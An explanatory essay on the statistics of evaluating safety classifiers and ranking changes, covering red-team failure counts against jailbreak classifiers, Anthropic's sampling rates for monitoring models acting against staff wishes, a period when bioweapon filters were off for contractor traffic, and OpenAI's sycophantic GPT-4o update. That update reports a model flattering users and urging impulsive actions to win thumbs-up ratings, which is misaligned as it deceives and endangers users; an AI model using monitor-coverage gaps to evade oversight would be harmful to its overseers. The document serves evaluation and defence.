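A team can write a rollback rule for crashes or return visits because it can count both, but it can't count the harm that a safety classifier misses. After changing a classifier, the team can therefore learn within days whether the new version wrongly blocks fewer people, but may never learn whether the new version lets more harm through.

### Reviewing a sample of flags

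False positives are easy to estimate because they are all among the conversations the classifier flagged. Reviewers label a random sample of these. If they read 400 and find that 336 are harmless, the estimated precision is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 20%. If the classifier flags 595 conversations per million, about 500 of them are false positives, give or take 20.

To compare two versions, the team should use false positives per million requests rather than precision, which also falls when harm becomes rarer.

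### When reviewers find nothing

Missed harm is scattered among the conversations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and find no harmful ones. If the true share of harmful conversations is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

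For 3,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.1%, so the audit can't rule out 1,000 misses per million.

The classifier in the first section's example caught 95 harmful conversations per million and missed 5. After an audit of 3,000 conversations found no harmful ones, its developers could say only that it missed at most about 1,000 per million, which means recall is at least 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 9%. To lower that limit to 5 misses per million, reviewers would have to read 600,000 conversations without finding a harmful one. At one minute each, that would take 10,000 hours.

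Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they recognise only 80% of harmful conversations, the upper bound from the sample of 3,000 rises to 1,250 per million. Wrongly flagging harmless conversations can be even more misleading. If reviewers did this for one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would report about three cases in the sample, and the team would estimate 1,000 misses per million even if there were none. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one flags.

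### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the classifier's scores are informative, most of the harmful conversations it misses should score just below the threshold. The team can read more of the conversations in that range and correct for the oversampling by counting each harmful one as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Off-policy estimation weights clicks the same way.

Suppose the classifier correctly flags 320 harmful conversations per million, and reviewers can again read 3,000 of the unflagged ones.

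| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Lower | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

The estimate is 80 misses per million, which puts recall at 320 / 400 = 80%. The 95% interval for the misses near the threshold is 46 to 130, which gives a recall of 71% to 87%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would most likely have found no misses.

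This precision depends on the assumption that low-scoring conversations contain almost no harm. The audit provides little evidence for that, because finding no harm in 1,000 of them still allows about 3,000 misses among the 990,000, which would put recall below 10%. Reviewing more conversations near the threshold leaves more possible misses than a simple random sample would. The extra review near the threshold helps most when the team has another reason to trust the low scores, such as a second detector that works differently and also finds no harm there.

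The weights also require a known chance of selection for every conversation, which some real monitoring systems don't provide. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, lists how often Anthropic checks its staff's AI use for signs of a model acting against their wishes. One monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves software tools, and 0.02% of everything else. A case found in these groups would count as 4, 500 or 5,000 cases, respectively. But the company applies the 0.02% rate inconsistently, so the last weight is unreliable.

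Low sampling rates also make single incidents easy to miss. An incident that leaves 10 records in the traffic sampled at 0.2% has about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample. A second stage then filters out false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the true positives. An estimate based on the reviewed cases would also have to correct for that loss.

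Another way to estimate recall is to collect harmful cases from a separate source. Suppose a new classifier runs in shadow mode while users report 20 conversations that reviewers confirm as harmful. If the classifier flagged 16 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, with an interval of 56% to 94%. This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to report obvious harm, which is also easier for a classifier to detect.

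### What an 85% fall in fallbacks leaves open

Biology-related fallbacks fell 85% after Anthropic's August update to Claude Fable 5. This figure counts flagged requests, and recall could have changed in very different ways while producing the same fall. Suppose the old classifier sent 2,000 requests per million to the fallback, and 100 of those were dangerous.

| | Fallbacks | Dangerous | Harmless |
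|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| New classifier, detection kept | 300 | 99 | 201 |
| New classifier, detection lost | 300 | 40 | 260 |

Anthropic reported only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content, and "generally" could mean 80% or 99% of the time. Fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases.

One figure missing from the claim is each version's recall on the same set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, reported with the size of the set. If the new version caught all 200 requests in such a set, we could be 95% confident that its recall on similar requests was at least 98.5%.

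The other is the number of dangerous requests among those that the old version would have blocked and the new one allows. As in a shadow run, reviewers can check this group alone, which in the example contains 1,700 requests per million. If they read 3,000 of these requests and found none dangerous, the update could have added at most about 1.7 misses per million. If they instead read 3,000 requests from all unflagged traffic and found none dangerous, the upper bound would be about 1,000 misses per million. Because Anthropic also rewrote the policy, reviewers would need to label the requests under both the old rules and the new ones.

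### Red-team results as statistics

Companies also pay people to attack a classifier, a practice called red-teaming, and count how often they succeed, though the counts are usually small. This measures resistance to determined attackers, who are too rare in ordinary traffic for random audits to test it.

Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a single method to get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious failure when a method got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals below are calculated assuming that failures are independent.

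| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate is less than half the older system's, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries in that comparison, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally strong, each of the 15 failures would have a 24.5% chance of being the exchange classifier's, and the chance of it having two or fewer would be about 25% (one-sided p = 0.25). For the cascade against the older system, p is about 0.11. Even when the two newer designs are combined, with 7 failures in 795,000 queries, p is about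 0.08.

The newer designs may well be stronger, but the test was too small to show it. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the older system's failure rate would have required roughly 2.5 million queries per system.

The true uncertainty is larger still, because queries are not independent. One person may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and a person who succeeds once can often succeed again with a variation. If the 13 failures came from four people, the evidence would be closer to four observations than to 13. The conditions also differed, because the older classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer ones protected Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt this mattered much. They also changed the questions and rewards before testing the cascade.

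The time taken to find a failure is another possible measure. Four of the methods that beat the older system worked on all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one such method beat the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. A single discovery is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is much harder to beat. If the chance of success per hour is constant, one 100-hour discovery is compatible with a true average as low as 27 hours. Averaging only the successes also ignores the hours spent by everyone who found nothing.

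In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions from the final design, which adds probes. The rule for zero cases gives an upper bound of 3 / 1,700, or about one such discovery per 570 hours. That bound applies only to people with skills and tools similar to the testers'. Nobody in the bounty programme had found such a method against the earlier cascade, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. From Anthropic's risk report, thezvi concludes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much more effective than the company's other sources at finding new ways past the safeguards.

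Developers could compare the old and new classifiers more fairly by randomly assigning attackers to one or the other, giving everyone the same questions and rewards, and counting successful attackers rather than queries. They could then analyse the results like an A/B test, with the attacker as the unit of analysis.

### Prevalence on large platforms

Social media platforms can measure a safety change more easily than chatbot developers can, because harmful content is more common on their services and a post can have thousands of viewers. Meta and YouTube both estimate the prevalence of harmful content by having reviewers label a sample of views.

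Meta publishes the result as a 95% confidence interval. A range of 0.06% to 0.07% means that six or seven of every 10,000 views were of violating content. A simple random sample would need about a million views to produce a range that narrow, so Meta samples more heavily from the kinds of views more likely to contain violations. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist content, the samples often contain too few cases for an estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit.

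Prevalence covers harm that the platform failed to stop before people saw it, so it is a better measure of missed harm than the number of removals. Removals can rise because the classifier has improved or because users are posting more abuse. Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material have the same ambiguity. The company made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against a list of known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. These figures count detections, so they don't measure how much the classifier missed. The known images could help test the classifier's recall if it wasn't trained on them.

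### Meta's change in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta set out to reduce mistaken removals. It said it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in 10 of these removals may have been mistakes. Its automated systems had looked for all kinds of violations, but Meta said it would now focus them on illegal content and severe harms, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. It also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing content, stopped most demotions based on predicted violations and began using language models to recheck some cases.

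Raising a threshold should reduce mistakes and let more violations through, and Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 is consistent with both effects. Enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about 50% from the previous quarter. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content, but it rose for two kinds on Facebook.

| Content on Facebook | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
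|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06% to 0.07% | 0.07% to 0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06% to 0.07% | About 0.09% |

Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a surge of such posts in March. It attributed the rise in violent content partly to more posting and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, because Meta compared two periods instead of keeping a random group of users under the old thresholds. The increases are small in absolute terms, but violent content rose from about 6.5 views in 10,000 to 9, an increase of nearly 40%.

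Later in 2025, Meta said that weekly mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. For the third quarter, it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, a modest improvement on the 80% to 90% implied by its estimate for December 2024. Mistakes can fall much more than precision rises if a platform also removes less. Suppose it used to make 100 removals, 15 of them wrong, and now makes 40, four of them wrong. Mistakes have fallen by 73%, but precision has risen only from 85% to 90%. Meta's two figures also cover different regions, so they can't show how much of the fall came from better decisions.

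Prevalence rose again in the third quarter for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. This time, Meta attributed the rise mainly to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Such changes make the new figures hard to compare with the old ones. Relabelling some of the earlier samples under the new procedure would show how much of the rise was real.

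The January policy changes cause a similar problem for hate speech. Meta narrowed its definition of hate speech, so some posts that would have counted toward prevalence in 2024 no longer do.

### Why appeals mislead

Platforms also publish how many removals users appeal and how many of those they overturn. The overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals, so it can differ from the error rate. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, and 10% are mistakes. Users appeal 5% of the mistaken removals and 1% of the correct ones. Of the appealed removals, reviewers reverse 80% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the correct ones.

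| | Removals | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct | 900,000 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 4,450 |

The true error rate is 10%, but the overturn rate is 32%, and overturned decisions make up only 0.4% of all removals. A critic could quote the 32% and the platform the 0.4%, and both would greatly misstate the error rate.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the platform hides the appeal button and half as many people use it, overturned removals fall by half even though the classifier hasn't improved. If a new classifier stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining appeals are about closer cases, and the overturn rate may fall faster than the error rate. More generous reviewers would raise the overturn rate even if the original decisions stayed the same.

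A random sample of removals avoids these problems if reviewers label it without knowing the original decision or whether anyone appealed.

### Traffic that the classifier never checked

Audits can also fail by leaving out some traffic. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

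The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the recording of flags, so reviewers received no flags from this traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could have kept out someone seeking to build a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written in the stored conversations. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

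| Source of the transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, describes a manual check of the 62 remaining transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

This is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, but the model may have missed misuse in the others. A random audit could not rule that out, because finding no harm in 3,000 of the 133 million exchanges would still allow for about 133,000 harmful ones. The red-team exercises are a better check. If Anthropic knows which ones asked for dangerous biological content, it can estimate Sonnet 5's recall from the share of those that the model flagged, at least for people who attack in the same way.

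Anthropic also argues that help with a biological weapon would only matter if someone used the model repeatedly over weeks. If that is right, the review did not need high recall. Even if it caught only 30% of dangerous transcripts, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one from a person who produced 20. That calculation assumes each transcript is caught or missed independently, which would not be true for someone who disguised every request the same way. thezvi disputes the premise, arguing that a single exchange could substantially help someone stuck on one particular problem.

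Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since revised that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, the company is mainly concerned that the gap makes other undiscovered mistakes of this kind more likely. The August report describes another such mistake, in which a wrongly configured filter failed to remove unwanted training data for several generations of models.

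Counting flags could have revealed the contractor gap quickly. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, the classifiers should have produced about 200 flags a day. Even at a hundredth of that rate, they would have produced about 14 a week, and the chance of a week with none would have been less than one in a million. But a check for zero flags has to be run separately on each source of traffic, because the missing flags would hardly change the company's total.

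*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending known harmful test inputs through each filter to confirm that it responds, and keeping the logs independent of the switch that controls blocking. Test inputs reach only the routes that engineers remember to include, so the team should also compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the classifier scored. On the contractor platforms, the number scored would have been zero.

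## When the measured signal improves and users may not benefit

A team can log all its traffic, run its tests correctly and still make a product worse for its users if it chooses versions by a proxy for user benefit, such as watch time. One poor choice may do little harm, but teams choose among new versions repeatedly, and each time they favour whatever raises the proxy.

### Repeated selection on a flawed metric

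Suppose a video app tests 10 new rankers each month and launches the one with the largest measured rise in daily watch time. The measured rise has three parts: extra time users are glad they spent, extra time they later regret, and random error. Assume the parts vary independently from ranker to ranker, each averages zero, and each minute users regret cancels the benefit of a minute they are glad they spent.

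In the early months, the standard deviation between rankers is 4 seconds for valued time, 2 for regretted time and 4 for random error. The combined standard deviation is √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6 seconds. The best of 10 rankers is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the winner appears to add 9.2 seconds. On average, valued time, regretted time and random error contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances, 16 to 4 to 16.

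Later, once the team has made all the obvious improvements, new rankers no longer differ in valued time, but they still differ as much as before in the other two parts.

| Seconds per day | Measured gain | Random error | Valued time | Regretted time | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early month | 9.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | +3.1 |
| Later month | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

After four early months and nine later ones, the tests have shown gains totaling 99 seconds, but watch time has actually risen by 33 seconds, and users are no better off than at the start.

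A long holdout would show that the gain was 33 seconds rather than 99, but it would not show the regret, because it, too, measures watch time. More precise tests would increase the regret. With no random error, each later winner would add 3.1 regretted seconds instead of 1.4, because the team would be better at finding rankers that add regretted time.

Watch time was a useful metric in the early months, when rankers differed more in the time users valued than in the time they regretted. A team that checked watch time against user satisfaction then would have found that the two rose together, and could have kept trusting the metric long after it stopped being useful.

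### What Twitter's ranker favoured

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranker of Twitter, now called X. The ranker ordered tweets by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent on a tweet. For each of 806 US users, the researchers collected the first 10 tweets the ranker would have shown and the 10 latest tweets from accounts the user followed. This comparison helps separate the ranker's influence from the user's choice of whom to follow.

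The users then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. The table shows how the ranker's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Tweet expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
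| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet selected by the ranker was angrier than about 68% of the latest tweets.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether users benefit. Users did not want the political tweets that the ranker favoured, but they slightly preferred its choices overall. The audit is therefore evidence that the ranker chooses political tweets badly, but not that engagement ranking serves people badly in general.

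Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that put the tweets each user said they wanted first. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranker's feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side. Each simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, so a real platform might get a different result.

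The audit has other limits. It captured feeds at single moments, so it can't show lasting effects on users. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The ranker also influences whom people follow, so even the latest tweets from those accounts partly reflect its earlier rankings.

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that people's actions reveal what they value, and that survey answers may not predict what people do. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranker than with a chronological feed. They also cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already use survey answers in ranking and that doing so can improve retention.

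However, people can spend more time on a platform without benefiting more from it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

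The switch also moved these users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning the ranker off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranker led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Turning a ranker off therefore doesn't undo its effects, so a test that only turns it off can miss them.

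### Likes and replies

"Engagement" combines signals that can conflict. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values posts expressed. Posts from followed accounts generally matched the user's values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the ranker promoted tended to express values the user ranked low, with a correlation of −0.15.

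The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. For Democrats, the correlations were 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. People often reply to disagree, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

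Suppose post A has a 1% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like, while post B has a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a like. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, A scores 27 × 1 + 5 = 32, and B scores 27 × 0.2 + 20 = 25.4. The ranker puts A first, although four times as many people would like B.

Lowering the weight on replies would be easy to test, but the evidence for it is still thin. The engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not run an experiment to test whether replies cause the mismatch. Some people may also find arguing in replies worthwhile.

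### Experiments with outside rankers

Researchers can now test other rankers without a platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as the page loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; study published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. Each group had its own control group.

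Among the 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). In surveys shown in the feed, seeing fewer such posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

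Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and expect any real effect to be small. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out losses that a platform would consider serious.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that measured usage more precisely. It tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The rankers promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, or added news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. The table shows their average effects.

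| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.5 degrees |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes per day |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes per day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes per day |
| Index of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

A team that looked only at time spent would approve these rankers on X and reject them on Facebook. A team that looked only at hostility would approve them everywhere, and one that asked people about their experiences might reject them everywhere. The experiment found no effect on well-being.

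The averages also combine rankers with different results. Adding news reduced the hostility index by 0.044 standard deviations but made reported experiences worse by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening reported experiences, so it looks like the better candidate.

The fall in hostility is modest evidence by itself, since the study had 10 main outcomes and this one was significant only at the 5% level. Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes it more credible. A full release could have a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave creators no reason to change what they posted.

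Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

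The third feed demoted toxic posts and people who posted extremely often. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed had not significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared, so a team that relied on those actions alone would probably have missed the difference in enjoyment. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on other platforms.

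### Asking people whether they would return

Platforms can also add survey answers to the signals a ranker learns from. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a survey about individual videos in a recommendation feed. People rated how likely they were "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this" on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey could appear after any recommended video, including skipped ones, and produced 63,708 answers from 18 countries.

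The researchers then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return to watch videos the next day. They compared the question with two others, asked separately, about whether the video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests. The baseline model already used 28 days of past behaviour, the same day's activity and information about the video.

| Information in the model | Accuracy | AUC |
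|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Baseline + likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Baseline + worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| Baseline + match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It raised AUC from 0.630 to 0.700 for people with little recorded activity. Knowing whether people found a video worth their time did not significantly help, which is more informative than finding that a question about returning predicts returning. One answer about one video may not reflect a person's overall experience, but the result is also consistent with people returning for reasons other than benefit.

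Few people answer surveys, so the researchers trained a model to predict each user's answer for each video from predicted engagement, past behaviour, the video's content and negative feedback. The ranker then promoted videos with a predicted chance above 76% of a "likely" or "very likely" answer, and demoted those below 38%. This live version uses only predicted answers, so the gains in the table don't show how well it works.

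In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranker had these effects:

- Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (± 0.026).
- The rate of likes rose by 0.169% (± 0.100), and the rate of skips fell by 0.188% (± 0.085).
- Reported content fell by 1.36% (± 0.11).
- "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6% (± 1.3).

The paper describes these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only percentages make sense for a count such as sessions. The rise in sessions is about one extra session per 3,300, and its interval barely excludes zero. The falls in complaints are larger and are better evidence that the feed improved. However, the researchers had trained the model partly on negative feedback, which is close to training it to avoid videos that attract such feedback.

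Return is also a proxy for value to users. People come back out of habit, because their friends use the app, or because it sends notifications, and the reminders to go to sleep in the Chinese experiment also brought people back at night. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting next-day return and running a two-week test do not establish longer-term value. A stronger test would run both rankers for several months and then ask users in each group whether their time was well spent.

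### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation within days, and a longer post-mortem followed on May 2.

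OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An extra signal can change what the model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

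| Weight on thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours honesty at a weight of 10% and flattery above about 33%, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had similarly weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

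The model then passed most of its checks. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on these measures, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the new training signal. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

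Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their comments were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on tests. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have caused new faults.

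The first post-mortem blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but someone whom a chatbot flatters for months may remain satisfied throughout. The second post-mortem set out new release rules:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
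- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Both post-mortems appeared within days of the rollback, so they contain commitments rather than evidence that the rules work. Such evidence would include how many releases testers have since blocked, what further tests of those models found, and how many faulty updates still reached users.

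### Choosing between the remedies

One response is to give users more control. OpenAI already let people write standing instructions for ChatGPT, and after the rollback it promised a choice of default personalities. Controls help people whose wishes differ from the average, but many people never use them, as with Nextdoor's switch for restoring hidden comments. A prominent control can get more use, since 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were already using X's chronological feed rather than the default. But the people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to turn it off, so the company still has to choose a good default.

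Better proxies improve what every user sees by default. Survey answers provide information that clicks don't, especially about people with little recorded activity. But survey answers are scarce, and a ranker that gives people what they say they want may show them less content from the other political side. Once a team selects for a new proxy, it will also start favouring versions of the model that raise the proxy without helping users. To check whether raising the proxy still helps users, a team should keep at least one measure of benefit out of both training and routine selection.

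Setting limits on several metrics protects users better than improving a single metric. In the video-app example, if the team could measure regret and rejected every ranker that increased it, the ranker changes in the later months would do no harm. In the outside experiments, hostility, time spent and users' experiences moved in different directions, so such limits would often matter. The team still has to decide how much of one outcome it would give up for another, and a limit can't catch a fault that nobody measures. For example, OpenAI could have set strict limits on every metric in its A/B test and still released the sycophantic model.

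Expert testers can catch some behavioural faults in updates, but a vague objection will often be wrong. Suppose five of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to four faulty updates and 19 sound ones. Cancelling all 23 would discard the 19 sound updates, while ignoring the objections would release the four faulty ones.

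A better rule is that an objection delays the release until the team has tested the specific concern. For GPT-4o, testers could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new models endorsed it. If the old model had endorsed 20 of the plans and the new one 60, the difference would have been too large to attribute to chance, and the team would have had evidence for stopping the release.
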